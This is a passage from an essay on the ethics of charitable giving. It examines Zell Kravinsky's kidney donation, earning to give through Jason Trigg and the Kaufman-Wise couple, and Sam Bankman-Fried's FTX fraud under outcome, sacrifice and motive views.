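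Zell Kravinsky, a former university teacher from Philadelphia, made about $45 million in property. By 2003 he had given nearly all of it away, mostly to health causes, keeping a modest house and enough for his family's ordinary expenses. That July he gave a kidney to a woman he didn't know. His wife, a psychiatrist, opposed the donation, and he went to the hospital without telling her. Ian Parker told the story in the New Yorker in 2004, and Singer has often used it since.

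Kravinsky explained his decision to donate a kidney by putting the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000. He reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. This calculation assumes that the stranger would certainly die without his kidney, but she might have stayed on dialysis or received someone else's. It also leaves out the pain, the weeks of recovery, and the effect on his wife and four children.

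Kravinsky became famous for donating his kidney, but his money could do far more good. At GiveWell's recent estimate of $5,500 per life saved, $45 million spent on bed nets would save about 8,000 people. Kravinsky spent it on other things, and the size of a gift doesn't show what it achieved, but the money would have had to be very badly spent to do less good than one transplant. On the sacrifice view, the kidney was probably the greater gift. He lived frugally even when he was rich, so he may have missed the money as little as Snowden would have missed hers, but he almost certainly felt the effects of the operation.

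That doesn't make donating the kidney a mistake on the outcome view, which compares uses of the same resource. American law forbids selling a kidney, so he couldn't have used his to pay for bed nets. He could only keep it or give it to someone who needed it more. An effective altruist could object only if the operation had taken time or health from him he would otherwise have used to do more good.

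People disagree most about his motive. He acted on the principle that a stranger's life is worth as much as his own, and he applied it further than most people could bear to. He told Parker he wasn't sure that two other children should die so that one of his own could live. Wolf might ask what it is like to be his child, while a follower of Kant might respect him for acting on principle at such a cost to himself.

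Kravinsky's family also bore some of the risk. He accepted the risk to himself, but his wife didn't accept the risk of losing him. Someone who admires sacrifice can admire him for risking himself and still blame him for what he imposed on her. None of the three views resolves whether a parent needs a spouse's agreement before giving a kidney away, which is a question about what people owe their families.

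### Earning to give

In May 2013, the Washington Post journalist Dylan Matthews wrote about Jason Trigg, a 25-year-old computer science graduate who had joined a high-frequency trading firm in order to give away about half of what he earned, an approach known as "earning to give". Trigg's main charity was the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. According to the article, the charity could save a life for $2,500, and people in jobs like Trigg's could earn well over $100,000 a year. Giving $50,000 a year would save 20 people annually at that price, or about nine at the more recent estimate of $5,500 per life.

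Trigg does very well on the outcome view if his work does little harm. Defenders of earning to give often add that if he had turned the job down, the firm would have hired someone who would probably have given less away. Williams's utilitarian makes the same argument to George the chemist, and it has the same weakness in both cases. Even if Trigg's taking the job makes little difference to what the firm does, he might still mind being the one who does it. He apparently didn't, so Williams would have had no complaint about his integrity. Whether high-frequency trading is harmful, useful or neither is a question for economists, and the answer matters more to the result than anything about his character.

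How much Trigg sacrificed depends on what he would otherwise have had. A man who keeps $50,000 and could have kept $100,000 has given up a lot but is still comfortable. If Trigg would have preferred to do research, he gave that up as well. If he enjoyed writing trading software, he may have lost very little. Colvin would call all this "salary sacrifice", a term that describes Trigg better than the care worker, who has no car.

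The columnist David Brooks made a different objection in the New York Times that June. He didn't object to Trigg's motive but doubted that it would last. Brooks argued that people come to resemble those they work with, so someone who goes into finance to help children with malaria may gradually lose that purpose. Giving What We Can's records show that many people do stop giving, but not whether those in finance stop sooner.

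Kaufman and Wise offer better evidence on whether heavy giving can last, because they have published their accounts for years. Kaufman worked as a programmer at Google for much of that time, and Wise had trained as a social worker. In 2013 they had about $145,000 before tax left after their gifts, more than most American families live on. They could therefore give a lot without it being painful, as Kaufman recommended.

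Giving hadn't always been painless. Larissa MacFarquhar's 2015 book *Strangers Drowning* describes how Wise once wept over a candied apple because the money could have gone to someone who needed it far more. Wise also worried about whether she could justify the expense of having children. She decided that she could, and that giving up something she wanted so badly would make her miserable. The apple cost only a dollar or two, but on the sacrifice view it may have been one of the hardest things she considered giving up that year, which suggests that financial records show little about her loss. The couple later made it a rule to set a sum for charity and spend the rest without guilt, which made giving easier on her and probably easier to keep up.

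In 2022 Kaufman left Google for a lower-paid job on a project that looks for signs of new pandemics in sewage. The income he gave up won't be counted among his donations. If the project works, it may do more good than his donations did, though nobody can yet say by how much.

Few of those who say they earn to give donate as much as Trigg or Kaufman. In the 2020 survey, the median person in this group gave 4.58% of their income, or about $2,000, and only about 30% gave a tenth or more. Those who had joined the movement by 2014 gave around 20%. Some of the others had probably just started work, and some may give more when they earn more.

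### Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried is the most famous person to earn to give, and also the one who did the most to discredit it. MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and suggested that he take a well-paid job and donate. Bankman-Fried went to a trading firm, where by his own account he gave away about half his salary. He then founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, and in 2019 FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Forbes at one point estimated his fortune at about $26 billion. He said he would give almost all of it away, and in February 2022 his foundation started a fund through which it hoped to spend between $100 million and $1 billion that year.

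FTX collapsed in November 2022, when customers asked for their deposits and the exchange didn't have them. Alameda had been using the money for trading, loans, property and political donations. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The judge, who put the customers' losses at $8 billion, sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Bankman-Fried denied that he had meant to defraud anyone, and appealed.

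On the outcome view, the losses count against him along with the gifts. Effective Ventures, the charity that then included the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million in gifts. Other groups had hired people because they expected grants that never came. The bankruptcy lawyers later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts when FTX failed, with interest, so his defence argued that the loss was small. The judge answered that someone who steals money and wins by betting it in Las Vegas is still a thief.

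It is harder to say what the outcome view would imply if Bankman-Fried had covered the hole in the accounts, nobody had found out, and the money had saved thousands of lives. Someone who thinks only results matter can say that he took a reckless gamble with terrible odds, but that is a criticism of the odds rather than the theft. MacAskill and Pummer's rule against violating constraints does better, since it excludes theft even when theft would work. The modest form of the outcome view doesn't apply, because it is advice about resources that someone is giving away, and FTX's customers hadn't given Bankman-Fried anything, whereas even Pallotta's angriest riders had agreed to raise money for his events.

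The evidence about Sam Bankman-Fried's motives conflicts. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think rules against lying and stealing fitted with utilitarianism. If she was right, he may have sincerely wanted to help strangers and stolen for their sake, which is a problem for anyone who judges gifts only by motive. But days after the collapse, in messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, he seemed to agree that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He later said he hadn't expected her to publish them. Both accounts could be partly true, since people can want to do good and also enjoy the reputation.

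Sam Bankman-Fried's case is also a warning to people who judge givers by how much they sacrifice. Reporters liked to mention that he drove a Toyota Corolla and slept on a beanbag, but he was living in a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas at the time. Ellison told the court that he had thought a modest car would be better for his image. Erlandsson and colleagues found that people think better of a doctor who shares the hardships of the poor. Because outsiders often can't tell whether a sacrifice is real, a fraudster can take advantage of that at little cost.

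The main dispute is over how much blame the movement deserves. Its leaders condemned the fraud, and MacAskill pointed to passages against doing harm for good ends in a book he had published that August. But Time magazine reported in 2023 that people who had left Alameda in 2018 had warned several of those leaders about Bankman-Fried's conduct. Critics also think that a habit of counting only consequences made the fraud easier to justify. The high scores for instrumental harm in Law and colleagues' survey fit that suspicion, though they come from a questionnaire that participants completed for a $15 gift card. Many people commit fraud without ever having heard of utilitarianism, and nearly everyone who takes the pledge commits none. Bankman-Fried's case alone can't show whether the movement's ideas make fraud more likely. That would require comparing its members with similarly ambitious people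 in the same industries.
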